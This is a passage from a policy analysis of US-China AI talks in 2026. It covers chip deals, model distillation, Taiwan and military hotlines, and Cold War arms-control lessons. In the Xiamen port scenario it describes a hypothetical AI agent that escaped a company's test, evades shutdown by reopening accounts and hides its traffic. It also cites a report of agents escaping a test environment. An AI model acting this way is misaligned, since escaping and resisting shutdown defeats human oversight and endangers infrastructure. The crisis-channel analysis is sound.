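The earlier model of repeated dealing illustrates this. In it, China got 3 a year if both sides held back, 5 in a year of undetected cheating and 1 a year in an open race. Suppose chips delivered in advance raise China's payoff from an open race to 2 a year and change nothing else. Alternatively, suppose Washington grants access to chips one year at a time and ends that access if it detects cheating, and each year of access is worth an extra 1 to China. China would then get 4 a year for holding back, 6 for a year of undetected cheating and 1 a year once caught. The table gives the lowest d, the weight China places on next year, at which China would keep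 its word.

| Arrangement | If detection is certain | If the yearly chance is 25% |
|---|---|---|
| No chips | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Chips delivered in advance | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Access renewed each year | 0.40 | 0.73 |

The numbers are invented, but in this example the same concession can strengthen or weaken a promise. Even yearly access would not quite be enough if cheating were hard to detect and some other quarrel had a one-in-four chance of ending the deal each year. A patient government's d would then be about 0.71.

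Renting chips is the obvious way to grant access that Washington can withdraw, because a Chinese company that uses chips in Malaysia keeps none of them when the contract ends. The November rule restricts this kind of access by requiring licences, which officials could in principle grant on the condition that the customer follows certain safety practices. Neither government appears to have proposed this.

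Beijing might not want rented chips. Its officials worried about depending on American chips even when those chips would have been inside China, and renting them would make the dependence worse. The lack of H200 orders also complicates any simple version of the trade, because Washington can't get much in return for something China has been reluctant to accept. China would probably ask for Nvidia's best chips or for chipmaking machines instead. Machines would be particularly bad to trade for a promise, since they would keep producing chips long after a deal had collapsed.

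Triolo has instead suggested that Washington consider giving China some protection from the most dangerous new models. His example was Mythos, an Anthropic model with formidable hacking abilities that the company released only to a limited group. Lee wrote that Beijing feared American companies would build such tools, keep them from China and leave Chinese telephone networks and infrastructure exposed. Helping to repair those systems would address that fear without giving China any chips. It would still carry a risk, because attackers could use a list of the flaws before they are fixed.

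### Copied models and cyberattacks

Washington also accuses Chinese companies of copying American models. Bessent said on 21 July 2026 that the administration was finding evidence that Chinese models had been built on American ones, and that it did not condone the theft of intellectual property. The alleged method is distillation, in which a company puts a very large number of questions to a rival's model and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Asia Times has reported that Washington might impose sanctions on Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, for distilling an Anthropic model.

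The two tools Washington has used against China's technology companies, export controls and the 2015 pledge on commercial hacking, are not well suited to distillation. Export controls do less to prevent it because it needs far fewer chips than training a model from scratch. Asia Times even suggests that the controls pushed companies such as DeepSeek towards it. The 2015 pledge does not fit very well because the copier need not break into anything, and can instead open accounts and pay for the model's answers, in violation of the terms of service.

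Chinese state media has mostly responded by questioning American motives. Five days after Bessent's remarks, a Global Times commentary attributed Washington's alarm to how good China's models had become. It said the United States no longer expected to knock China out in one blow and was trying to keep its advantage for as long as possible. This may well be part of the motive, but it doesn't show whether the copying took place.

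Copying makes it harder for the leader to be cautious, because a rival may reproduce within months much of a model that took a year and billions of dollars to build. It also makes a decisive, permanent lead less likely, which should slightly reduce the fear that one secret advance would end the contest.

In November Bessent complained that people were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks. That is different from accusing the Chinese government of ordering the attacks. Many of China's best models are free to download, so a criminal in any country can run one without Beijing's knowledge. Beijing usually answers hacking accusations with denials and accusations of its own, but criminals could use these models to attack Chinese banks as easily as American ones. A shared rule on testing models before release would address that danger better than arguing over who started the hacking.

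### How a tariff or chip decision could stop the AI talks

A trade dispute could end the AI dialogue even if no one objected to the dialogue itself. If the truce lapses on 10 January and tariffs rise, Beijing will look for ways to show its anger. Cancelling a meeting on AI would do China very little harm, and much less than cutting off rare earths. The officials involved might also have no time for AI while they dealt with a trade war.

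A chip decision could have the same effect, and the November rule was a partial test of this. Washington issued it on the day Trump left for Asia, three days before he met Xi in Shenzhen. China protested, but the meeting went ahead and the presidents discussed AI. According to Bessent, they also agreed on a new military commitment.

That is encouraging, but Xi was hosting the summit and had tariff cuts to gain from good relations. Data centres also have 90 days, until about mid-February 2027, to get a licence, so Chinese companies may not feel the full effect until after the Miami summit and the end of the truce. Beijing has not withdrawn its threat of countermeasures.

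The rule also links the two subjects within the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen anything like it, according to Stan. Bessent runs the Treasury, so the Chinese officials who discuss AI incidents with him are dealing with the head of a department that helped cut off their companies' access to rented chips.

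Linkage can also weaken a deal by discouraging officials from complaining about violations. Officials suspected Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to it. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. The Commerce and Justice Departments replied that investigators had been looking into the company since 2024. If Trump was right, an official who found signs that China was breaking an AI agreement might face the same pressure to keep quiet until after the next summit.

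Keeping chips off the AI agenda in September helped. The Chinese delegation had used the only round of the Geneva talks to complain about export controls. This time the two governments agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel within a week of Bessent's proposal, and Beijing could not delay either one to get a concession on chips. Chen Xia had predicted "a handful of toothless risk management clauses", and the result was close to that. With chips excluded, Washington had little to offer in return for stronger commitments.

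The exclusion applied only to what the negotiators discussed. It did not stop Washington from tightening the controls eight weeks later or oblige Beijing to keep talking after the change. The two governments could promise to keep the incident channel open whatever happens over tariffs and chips. They would give up almost nothing by doing so, but neither appears to have made that promise.

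## Taiwan and the military hotlines

The AI talks survived a new chip rule in November 2026, but a crisis over Taiwan would be a harder test. China regards the self-governing island as its own territory and has not ruled out taking it by force, while the United States is its main arms supplier. If American and Chinese forces came close to fighting there, both governments would badly need a way to explain an AI accident to each other, but China has cut off contact at such moments before.

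### When Beijing stopped answering

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane off Hainan, an island in southern China. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane made an emergency landing on the island. Three years earlier the two governments had agreed to set up a telephone line between their presidents, but nobody seems to have used it. For hours, Chinese officials did not return the American embassy's calls. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days, until the US government sent a letter saying it was very sorry for the pilot's death and for landing without permission.

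Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan in August 2022. Two days after she left, China's foreign ministry cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation in five other areas, including climate change and drugs. The climate talks resumed that November, after Biden and Xi met in Bali, and high-level military talks resumed a year later.

On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon that had crossed the United States. Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart the same day. Beijing refused, and later said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a call.

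China also grew more aggressive towards American forces in the region after Pelosi's trip, according to *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024). The Biden–Xi summit at Woodside in November 2023 stopped the dangerous intercepts and restarted the talks. For about fifteen months before that, the risk of a collision was higher than usual and the people meant to manage it were not speaking to each other.

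The restored contacts were not secure either. The first round of nuclear arms control talks took place in November 2023, but in July 2024 China put off the second (Liang (2024), *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*). Its foreign ministry said American arms sales to Taiwan had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere", according to DW's *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024). In November 2024 Defence Minister Dong Jun declined to meet Austin in Laos, again citing arms sales. Robertson reported this three days after Biden and Xi had affirmed human control of nuclear weapons in Lima, so a fresh understanding between the presidents did not secure a meeting between their defence ministers.

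Taiwan may not have been the only reason China suspended nuclear arms control talks in July. A senior American defence official told Robertson he doubted that China's objection to arms sales was sincere. Kulacki (2024), in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here’s Why*, argues that disappointing earlier talks may also explain the decision. If arms sales were partly a pretext, pausing them would not be enough to keep a channel open.

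Beijing has also been selective about which contacts it cuts. Its measures in August 2022 did not stop trade talks, and a month after it put off the nuclear talks, its foreign minister agreed in principle to a second round of AI talks. It seems to cut the ones it thinks Washington values most, especially military ones. The AI incident channel may therefore be safer if the Treasury runs it than if the Pentagon does, though a tariff dispute would then be more likely to interrupt it.

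### Why the two governments see hotlines differently

American officials treat a hotline as a safety measure that is useful even when relations are bad. Robertson reports that they admit the military talks accomplish little, but think the world's most powerful militaries should speak regularly. When China put off the nuclear talks, the State Department complained that this undermined "strategic stability" and increased the risk of an arms race (AFP's *US regrets China decision to suspend arms talks* (2024)).

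Chinese leaders have treated contact more as a part of good relations, which they can withdraw when relations are bad. Withdrawing it as a protest takes little effort, is easy to reverse, and is much less dangerous than sending warships, at least in the short term.

Beijing also has a more serious objection, that hotlines and safety rules may encourage the United States to take more risks by making its patrols safer. American ships and planes patrol near China's coast much more often than Chinese ones patrol near America's, and Beijing wants the American patrols to stop. In Singapore in June 2023, Li Shangfu, then China's defence minister, argued that the best way to avoid accidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to keep away. From that point of view, some risk of a collision is useful because it may discourage the patrols.

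The objection is coherent, but Beijing has not applied it consistently. In 2014 it agreed with Washington on rules for safe encounters at sea and in the air, and officers from both countries still review them each year. But Beijing could raise a similar objection to the AI channel. If American companies' agents kept breaking into Chinese networks and Washington apologised over the channel each time, Beijing might decide that the channel mainly excused careless testing.

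Some of the silence may be because China's armed forces answer to the Communist Party, and an officer who picks up the phone may have no authority to say anything until the leadership has agreed on a position. Even the defence minister's role is largely ceremonial, according to Robertson. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* notes that the United States has long avoided suggesting that he is the right counterpart for its defence secretary, so the two countries have not settled who should be on the line. Standing instructions to the officer on duty might fix this, though better relations would not.

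The United States has also withheld contact. It suspended military exchanges after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, and in 2023 Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing over the balloon. But postponing a visit is less dangerous than refusing a call during an incident.

### The line to Moscow

On 20 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline. During the crisis, important messages between the leaders had taken hours to arrive. The Soviet embassy in Washington sent its urgent reports home by commercial telegram, and a bicycle courier collected them.

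The hotline opened that August. It carried text instead of speech, which gave leaders time to think and translators time to check the wording. Operators tested it every hour.

The Washington–Moscow hotline had its first serious use during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, apparently by mistake, and an American aircraft carrier sent planes towards it. President Johnson told Moscow over the hotline that the planes were only going to investigate, and Soviet forces could check his explanation against where the planes went. An AI alert would have to do something similar, explaining an alarming event before the other side could guess at its meaning.

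The US–Soviet hotline stayed in service through the Soviet invasions of Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan. McGuire traces the hotline to the shock of the Cuban missile crisis and writes that an equivalent crisis over AI might change Beijing's attitude. But he rejects waiting for one, because that would be gambling on a disaster.

China's history only partly fits this argument, because a frightening crisis doesn't always make a government willing to talk. In March 1969 Chinese and Soviet troops fought on their border, and the two nuclear powers seemed close to a larger war. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, tried to telephone the Chinese leadership, but the Chinese operator reportedly refused to connect him.

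### Taiwan at the three meetings of 2026

Xi raised Taiwan each time he met Trump in 2026. In May he called it the most important issue between the two countries and warned that mishandling it would lead to "clashes and even conflicts", according to CSIS. Trump said afterwards, "The last thing we want is a war that's 9,500 miles away." In September Xi urged Trump to adopt the "correct position" of opposing Taiwanese independence, according to Chinese state television (DeCamp's *Xi Tells Trump To Handle Taiwan Issue ‘Carefully’ During Oval Office Meeting* (2026)). Trump said they had not spent much time on the subject. Neither government's list of results mentioned Taiwan, as Taiwan's representative in Washington pointed out (IANS's *Taiwan presses Trump on $14 billion arms deal* (2026)).

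In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump to "do the right thing" on Taiwan and avoid major disruptions to relations, Xinhua reported. It said Trump replied that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence. Earlier presidents said the same, and Xi wants the stronger word "oppose". So even in Beijing's account, Trump conceded nothing new. His ambassador to China, David Perdue, had said in September that US policy on Taiwan was unchanged (The Jerusalem Post's *Taipei official*).

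Arms sales are the most likely cause of the next quarrel. The Trump administration approved $11 billion of weapons for Taiwan in December 2025, more than Biden approved in four years. China responded with large military drills around the island, according to DeCamp's *During Taiwan Visit, Rep. McCaul Says He’s ‘Confident’ Trump Will Advance Massive* (2026). A second package, worth $14 billion and including air defence missiles, would be the largest ever. Congress has approved it and Taiwan has reportedly paid. But it was still on hold at the end of September, according to ABC News' *Taiwan says US arms sales to island are unchanged* (2026), and Trump does not appear to have approved it by early December.

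Trump has called US arms sales to Taiwan a "very good negotiating chip". Harding, an analyst at the conservative Heritage Foundation, treats the remark as a warning sign and argues that delaying weapons to please Beijing would link them to every other negotiation (Harding 2026, *Predictability Without Breakthrough*). In September, however, Trump told Xi that the sales were routine and asked whether China would like to buy American arms too (Finley 2026, *White House jokes that Trump could sell weapons to China and Taiwan*).

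The $14 billion package may already have put the AI deal at risk. A week before the September summit, Beijing reportedly warned that it would cancel the meeting if Washington approved the sale, according to *Arms, chips and communiqués* (2026). The presidents announced the AI incident channel at that summit, so if the warning was real, approving the missile sale could have prevented the announcement.

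Trump can avoid this choice by leaving the package on hold, but each delay gives Beijing more reason to think such threats work. If he approves it, Beijing's response is hard to predict. Dong's refusal in Laos followed sales worth at most about $2 billion, a seventh of the pending package. Yet the $11 billion sale did not stop Trump's visit five months later. Beijing also had more to gain from good relations in 2026, when it had a tariff truce to protect, than in the last weeks of Biden's presidency.

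A war or blockade would do much more damage than a cancelled meeting. American AI companies depend heavily on chips made in Taiwan, so they could lose much of their supply. Both armed forces would also have strong reasons to rush new AI systems into use.

### The unsigned memorandum

In September the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua. Officials met about it in Washington on 2 and 3 November, led by a Pentagon director responsible for China policy and a Chinese senior colonel. They discussed "additional channels" for managing a crisis, as Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) reports, but announced no text.

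Washington may be responsible for the delay. The Russian magazine Profile (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reported on 15 November that disagreements within the US administration were slowing the talks. The two sides were trying to finish before the Shenzhen summit, but they do not appear to have signed anything there or since. If this second-hand report is right, the usual view that Washington is eager and Beijing is reluctant is too simple.

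Other military contacts are going fairly well. US and Chinese officers held their annual talks on maritime safety in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). Beijing had cancelled these talks after Pelosi's visit. When asked about reports that the US defence secretary might soon visit, a Chinese defence spokesman did not confirm a visit but said that China "values strategic communication with the U.S. military" (Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026)).

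A signed memorandum would help most if it specified who must answer, how quickly, and whether the line stays open when other talks stop. China refused a call from US defence secretary Lloyd Austin in 2023 even though the two countries had a working defence line.

### An AI agent in a Chinese port

Suppose Trump approves the arms package for Taiwan and China responds by practicing a blockade of the island. During the exercise, the cranes stop at Xiamen, a Chinese port facing Taiwan. Engineers find an AI agent in the port's scheduling software. It opens a new account whenever they close one, sends its traffic through rented computers in Malaysia and appears to run on an American model. Some Chinese generals think it is the start of an American attack.

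They might be right, but the agent might also have escaped from a company's test. Fortune reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had got out of a secure test environment for a second time. The agent could also belong to a criminal gang or a Taiwanese hacker. Its use of an American model would prove little, because customers all over the world use American models.

At 2.40 a message arrives over the incident channel. An American company has told Washington that it lost control of a test agent nine hours ago. The message includes a command that shuts the agent down and a list of two other ports the agent has entered, in Belgium and Texas.

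Chinese engineers could check much of this within minutes. If the command works, their port can operate again. If staff at the Belgian port confirm that they have the same problem, it becomes less likely that this was an attack aimed at the blockade. But none of this would show whether somebody released the agent on purpose, and an attacker might disrupt a port in Texas as cover.

A rough calculation shows how much such a message should reassure Beijing. Let p be its suspicion, before any message, that Washington ordered the attack. Let a be the chance that Washington would send this message if it had ordered the attack, and b the chance that it would send it after an accident. By Bayes' rule, the suspicion after the message is

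pa / [pa + (1−p)b].

The table shows what follows from some invented numbers. If the channel carries only words, Washington would send a warning after 90 percent of accidents, and a false one after 60 percent of deliberate attacks. If every warning has to include a working shutdown command, Washington would still send one after 90 percent of accidents, but after only 10 percent of deliberate attacks, because the command would undo the attack. The channel carries only words in every row except the one with a shutdown command.

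| What Beijing receives | Suspicion in a quiet year (5% before) | Suspicion in a Taiwan crisis (50% before) |
|---|---|---|
| A warning in words only | 3% | 40% |
| A warning with a working shutdown command | under 1% | 10% |
| No warning | 17% | 80% |
| A warning in words only, if Washington learns of half of all accidents too late | 7% | 57% |

In a crisis, a denial alone achieves little. Handing over the shutdown command is much more persuasive, because an attacker who wanted the port closed would not want to reopen it. But the command has to arrive early, since an attacker loses nothing by handing it over once the blockade fleet has missed its sailing time.

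Silence is more alarming once a channel exists, because Beijing expects a warning after a real accident. If the company told nobody, or the American duty officer was asleep, Beijing could mistake an ordinary failure to warn for a sign of guilt. In the last row, a prompt warning can increase suspicion if Washington often learns of accidents too late, because a government that ordered the attack would have known about it from the start. A rule requiring companies to report escaped agents to Washington immediately would therefore make American warnings both faster and more believable.

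All this assumes somebody in Beijing reads the message. In a Taiwan crisis, Chinese leaders might order officials to ignore the channel in protest, or the officer on duty might wait for permission to reply. Engineers might also refuse to run a command supplied by a possible enemy, at least until they had tested it on an isolated computer.

The two governments could reduce these problems by making the channel work without a conversation. Messages could be written and the channel tested regularly, as on the Moscow line. Each side could agree in advance that reading an alert or using its technical contents does not mean accepting the sender's explanation. Beijing could then refuse to talk to Washington, as it has before, and still use the command to restart its cranes.

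## Reagan, Gorbachev and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles

Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, began as adversaries but built enough trust to sign the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. Their countries went on to destroy 2,692 missiles, and the treaty stayed in force for 31 years. After Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to hold AI talks, an essay in The Cipher Brief compared the two pairs of leaders and called Trump and Xi "best positioned" to curb the dangers of AI. Declassified records from the 1980s support some of this optimism, but they also show that Reagan and Gorbachev failed on the question that most resembles AI.

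The treaty covered ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. According to the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987), the Soviet SS-20 carried three warheads and could reach all of Western Europe. From late 1983 the United States deployed its own missiles in Europe, including the Pershing II, which could reach Soviet targets so quickly that Gorbachev called it "a gun pressed to our temple" (Savranskaya and Blanton, *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*). Reagan had proposed in 1981 that both sides scrap all such missiles, but Moscow refused, and its negotiators walked out in November 1983.

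### Geneva, 1985

Reagan and Gorbachev first met in Geneva in November 1985. Neither side expected much, and officials had not drafted a final statement, according to the National Security Archive's *To the Geneva Summit* (2005). The two leaders still declared that "nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a statement that Trump, Xi and Putin repeated in Shenzhen 41 years later.

They argued mostly about the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's programme to develop a shield against nuclear missiles, partly in space. Gorbachev feared that it would help the United States attack first. Reagan promised that it would not, and offered to share the technology. Neither persuaded the other, but Gorbachev realised that Reagan believed in the shield because he hated nuclear war, and was not simply serving arms manufacturers. Reagan saw that Gorbachev was genuinely afraid and willing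 to make concessions.

This did not make Reagan trust Soviet promises. The next month he reported that the Soviet Union had violated several agreements, including a ban on biological weapons and the 1963 limits on nuclear tests. In *Confirmation of Russian Violation and Circumvention of the INF Treaty*, Schneider (2026) quotes the report as evidence of a long record of Soviet cheating. Reagan still wanted a deal, but not one that relied on Gorbachev keeping his word.

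### One word at Reykjavík

Gorbachev proposed the next meeting, which took place in Reykjavík, Iceland, on 11 and 12 October 1986. American officials expected only to prepare for a later summit, but they had badly misjudged him. Both governments' papers, collected in *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006), show that he arrived ready to halve the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons and remove all intermediate-range missiles from Europe.

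By the second afternoon, Reagan and Gorbachev were discussing the abolition of all nuclear weapons. Reagan said that would be fine with him, and Gorbachev said they could do it. "Let's do it," said George Shultz, the US secretary of state, according to the American record of the session, the U.S. State Department's *Cold War* (1986).

Gorbachev's one condition was that both countries promise to stay for ten years in a 1972 treaty restricting missile defences, and to test space-based defences only in laboratories during that time. Reagan accepted the ten years but not the word "laboratories", because researchers eventually have to test their work outside. He asked Gorbachev to drop the word as a personal favour. Gorbachev replied that he would have understood a request to buy American grain, but this was a matter of principle, and they went home without an agreement.

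The American proposal had a commitment problem. If the Soviet Union gave up its missiles while American research went ahead, it might face a United States with a working shield in 1996 and have little left to threaten it with. Reagan's offer to share the shield was apparently sincere, but he had to leave office in January 1989, and his successors would have had to honour it. He told Gorbachev that in ten years they would meet again in Iceland and destroy the last two missiles together, but by then he would have had no authority over any missiles. Georgy Arbatov, a Soviet adviser, told the Americans that their proposal required "an exceptional level of trust" and that Moscow could not accept it.

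Savranskaya and Blanton wonder what would have happened if Gorbachev had accepted the offer to share SDI and left Washington to deliver on it. Within three weeks he had moved towards Reagan's position and was willing to allow some tests outside laboratories, though not in space. But Reagan's enthusiasm had not committed his own government, which was moving the other way. On 3 November Reagan signed a directive that left out what he had said in Reykjavík about abolishing all nuclear weapons. The US military chiefs then warned that even giving up ballistic missiles would require much higher spending on conventional forces.

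### Untying the package

In Reykjavík, Gorbachev had insisted that any deal to scrap intermediate-range missiles also cover long-range weapons and missile defence. In February 1987 he dropped that condition and offered a separate treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev made the case for doing so in a memo to him, which the National Security Archive summarises in *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019). Yakovlev based his argument on American politics more than on trust in Reagan, who was weak after the Iran–Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran, while the American right was strong. If Moscow wanted any agreement before Reagan left office, it had to offer something large soon. The day after the memo, the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, agreed. In notes of the meeting, which the Archive published as *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations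 on Nuclear and Space Armaments* (1987), the veteran diplomat Andrei Gromyko suggests that they "tear the SS-20s from the package", though he thought it a step backwards.

Savranskaya and Blanton give trust some of the credit. They argue that Gorbachev's fear of SDI had faded by early 1987 partly because two summits had made the United States seem less threatening. Soviet scientists' doubts that SDI could work also contributed. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *George Shultz, Nuclear Statecraft and the Vision for a World Free* (2021) goes further and credits Reykjavík with an "upward spiral of mutual trust".

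The spiral is hard to find in the Politburo's records. Two days after Reykjavík, Gorbachev told his colleagues that Reagan had shown "a caveman outlook", although he also called the summit a breakthrough. Later that month he complained that the Americans were retreating from what they had said there. He also had reasons, independent of Reagan, to want the treaty. The arms race was draining the Soviet economy, the treaty would remove the Pershing IIs, and Soviet military planners had privately concluded in the 1970s that their armies could not advance across a radioactive Europe.

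Trust may better explain how much Gorbachev conceded. The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States. The Soviet total included 239 Oka missiles, a new type that its makers had tested only to 400 kilometres, below the treaty's lower limit. At a meeting with Shultz in April 1987, Gorbachev agreed to include the Oka in the treaty, and he kept his top military negotiator, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, out of the room until they had finished discussing it. The defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, called the concession a "state crime". In May a West German teenager landed a small plane beside Red Square, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace Sokolov.

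The officers' case for keeping the Oka missile was weaker than they admitted. Savranskaya and Blanton found papers from October 1987, two months before the two leaders signed the treaty, in which Soviet officials put the missile's real range at up to 600 kilometres with a modification and advised against telling the Americans.

Reagan and Gorbachev each seem to have stopped believing that the other wanted a war. That made them willing to take risks and overrule sceptics at home. They still did not rely on each other to report their missiles honestly, and Reagan often quoted a Russian proverb, "trust but verify" (VOA, 2019). Jack Matlock, then the US ambassador in Moscow, said that Soviet acceptance of inspections also helped to create trust, because Moscow had refused them for decades.

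### Inspectors at the factory gate

The treaty banned both countries from having any of the missiles it covered, nuclear or conventional, and gave them three years to destroy their existing ones. When they signed it, they exchanged lists of every missile and launcher, with locations and technical details, and they had to update the lists every six months.

Roland Lajoie, who ran the new American inspection agency, describes in *The INF Treaty* how inspectors then checked the lists. In July and August 1988 his teams had 60 days to visit 133 Soviet facilities and compare what they found with what the Soviets had declared. Inspectors also watched missiles being destroyed and confirmed that former bases had closed. For 13 years they could return to listed sites at short notice. At the first destruction of SS-20s, at a secret test range, several Americans sheltered from the rain inside a missile's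 canister. Four years earlier, as a military attaché in Moscow, Lajoie would have been in serious trouble for going near the range.

The most unusual checks were at factory gates. Thirty Americans lived beside a missile plant at Votkinsk, in the Urals, and up to thirty Soviet inspectors lived near a rocket-motor plant at Magna, Utah. Votkinsk had stopped assembling SS-20s but still made the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. One stage of the SS-25 was nearly identical to a stage of the SS-20, differing by no more than six inches, so the Soviet Union might have hidden an SS-20 inside the casing of an SS-25. The Americans measured railway cars as they left, could look inside a canister eight times a year, and were about to install an X-ray machine large enough for a whole missile car.

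The treaty set up a Special Verification Commission, where officials from both sides could discuss suspected breaches and agree on details such as what equipment inspectors could bring. The commission had no power to rule against either side.

The Senate approved the treaty on 27 May 1988 by 93 votes to 5. Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger had attacked it for removing nuclear weapons from Europe while leaving the Soviet Union's larger conventional army in place. Senators also made Reagan obtain Moscow's agreement that several later clarifications were as binding as the treaty itself, which closed some gaps that an informal understanding would have left open.

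By the end of May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The Soviet Union broke up that December. Because the treaty bound the state, Washington could hold the successor states to it. Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan took an active part in carrying it out.

### Why zero is easier to check than a hundred

In Reykjavík the two sides had agreed that each could keep 100 warheads on intermediate-range missiles. In July 1987 Gorbachev accepted a ban on all such missiles instead. A month later American officials said this would make checking compliance much simpler, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty*.

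Violations of a total ban are easier to prove than violations of a limit. Suppose a country is hiding 20 missiles, and satellites and inspectors have a 10 percent chance of spotting each one. Under a total ban, a single sighting proves a violation, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. Now suppose the country may keep 100 missiles and secretly has 120. Its rival would expect to spot about 12, which is within the limit, and would have to find 101 at once to prove cheating. This calculation assumes that the country hides each missile separately. If it kept all 20 in one shed, they would be harder to find, but under a total ban one sighting would still prove a violation.

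A ban also removes things that would help a country cheat, such as trained crews and legal test flights. Without flight tests, an army can't be very sure that its hidden missiles work.

The August plan dropped the monitors at factory gates, on the theory that the factories would have nothing left to make. Caspar Weinberger, the US defence secretary, also worried that Soviet inspectors would learn about American technology unrelated to the treaty, which is the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe. The final treaty put the monitors back, probably because the SS-25, which was still legal, looked like the banned missile and made a total ban harder to check.

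China helped bring about the ban. Edward Rowny, an American arms negotiator, recalled in an interview for the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers that China and Japan had pressed Moscow to accept zero missiles everywhere, including Asia. They did not want SS-20s aimed at them, but tactfully argued that zero would be easier to verify.

### How the treaty ended

Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. According to American accounts, Russia began testing a new ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, in about 2008. Continuing them might not have exposed the missile, because inspectors could visit only listed sites and the monitors at Votkinsk were watching for ballistic missiles.

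From 2014 the State Department declared every year that Russia was violating the treaty, as the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* records. Russia denied it and said the disputed missile's range was under 500 kilometres. According to Russia Matters, a Harvard project, Russia accused the United States of violating the treaty too, by testing missile defences against target rockets that Russia considered banned missiles, flying armed drones, and putting a launcher in Romania that, on ships, fires long-range Tomahawk cruise missiles. Washington replied that the launcher in Romania could not fire Tomahawks without changes, including to its software.

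The American charge was more serious, because it concerned a missile that Russia had secretly developed and then deployed. But some of the Russian complaints had a basis. The treaty defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that flies mostly by aerodynamic lift, and it covered those that deliver weapons from the ground. Armed drones, which nobody had thought much about in 1987, arguably fit that definition, though Washington pointed out that drones return from their missions. The complaint about the launcher in Romania also had some support, because 16 days after the treaty ended, the United States fired a Tomahawk from a ground launcher of the same family. The Special Verification Commission met in 2016 and 2017 but did not resolve the disputes.

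In 2017 the first Trump administration responded to Russia's violation by beginning research on American missiles of the banned range with conventional warheads. The treaty allowed this research as long as it stopped short of flight tests. A former National Security Council official explains in New Paradigms Forum's *The INF Treaty’s Two Ghosts* that the aim was to give Russia "concrete incentives to change course". Russia kept the missile that broke the treaty. The United States had detected the violation, but it was slow to punish Russia, and the punishment was apparently too weak.

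Both governments had also begun to find the treaty less useful. Vladimir Putin had complained since 2007 that other countries could build missiles that Russia could not. China had quietly supported the ban in the 1980s but never joined it, and it built hundreds of such missiles, which gave Washington a reason to leave. In 2017 the American commander in the Pacific told Congress that more than 90% of China's land-based missiles would violate the treaty if China were a member.

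Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would withdraw, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019. The Senate had approved it in 1988 with 93 votes. That support from both parties probably helped the treaty last through five presidencies, but it did not prevent Trump from withdrawing without a Senate vote. In August 2025 Russia dropped its moratorium on deploying intermediate-range missiles.

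### The matching cuts of 1991

Reagan's successor, George H. W. Bush, used a much quicker method. On 27 September 1991 he announced that the United States would bring home and destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, and that in normal times its ships would no longer carry tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use in battle. Gorbachev announced similar Soviet cuts eight days later. The Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* lists both sets of pledges. They were made without a treaty or vote and did not provide for inspections.

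Bush was in a hurry because some Soviet officials had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991, and the Soviet state was collapsing. Thousands of its nuclear artillery shells were scattered across the country, and an American official called them "a potential disaster waiting to happen" in the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Acted to Help Gorbachev Control A-Arms*. Sokov and Potter's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* describes control over the weapons in Central Asia and the Caucasus as one of Moscow's main concerns too.

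Bush acted without waiting for a reply, and by the end of the next day no American bomber was on alert, for the first time in over 30 years. The American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, as Koch (2018) notes in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, though the initiatives were probably not the only cause. In January 1992, Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, renewed and somewhat widened Gorbachev's pledges, according to Corin, in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*. By the middle of that year, Moscow had brought its tactical warheads back to Russia from the other republics. Gorbachev's informal promise survived his departure and the end of the Soviet Union because Yeltsin also wanted to keep it.

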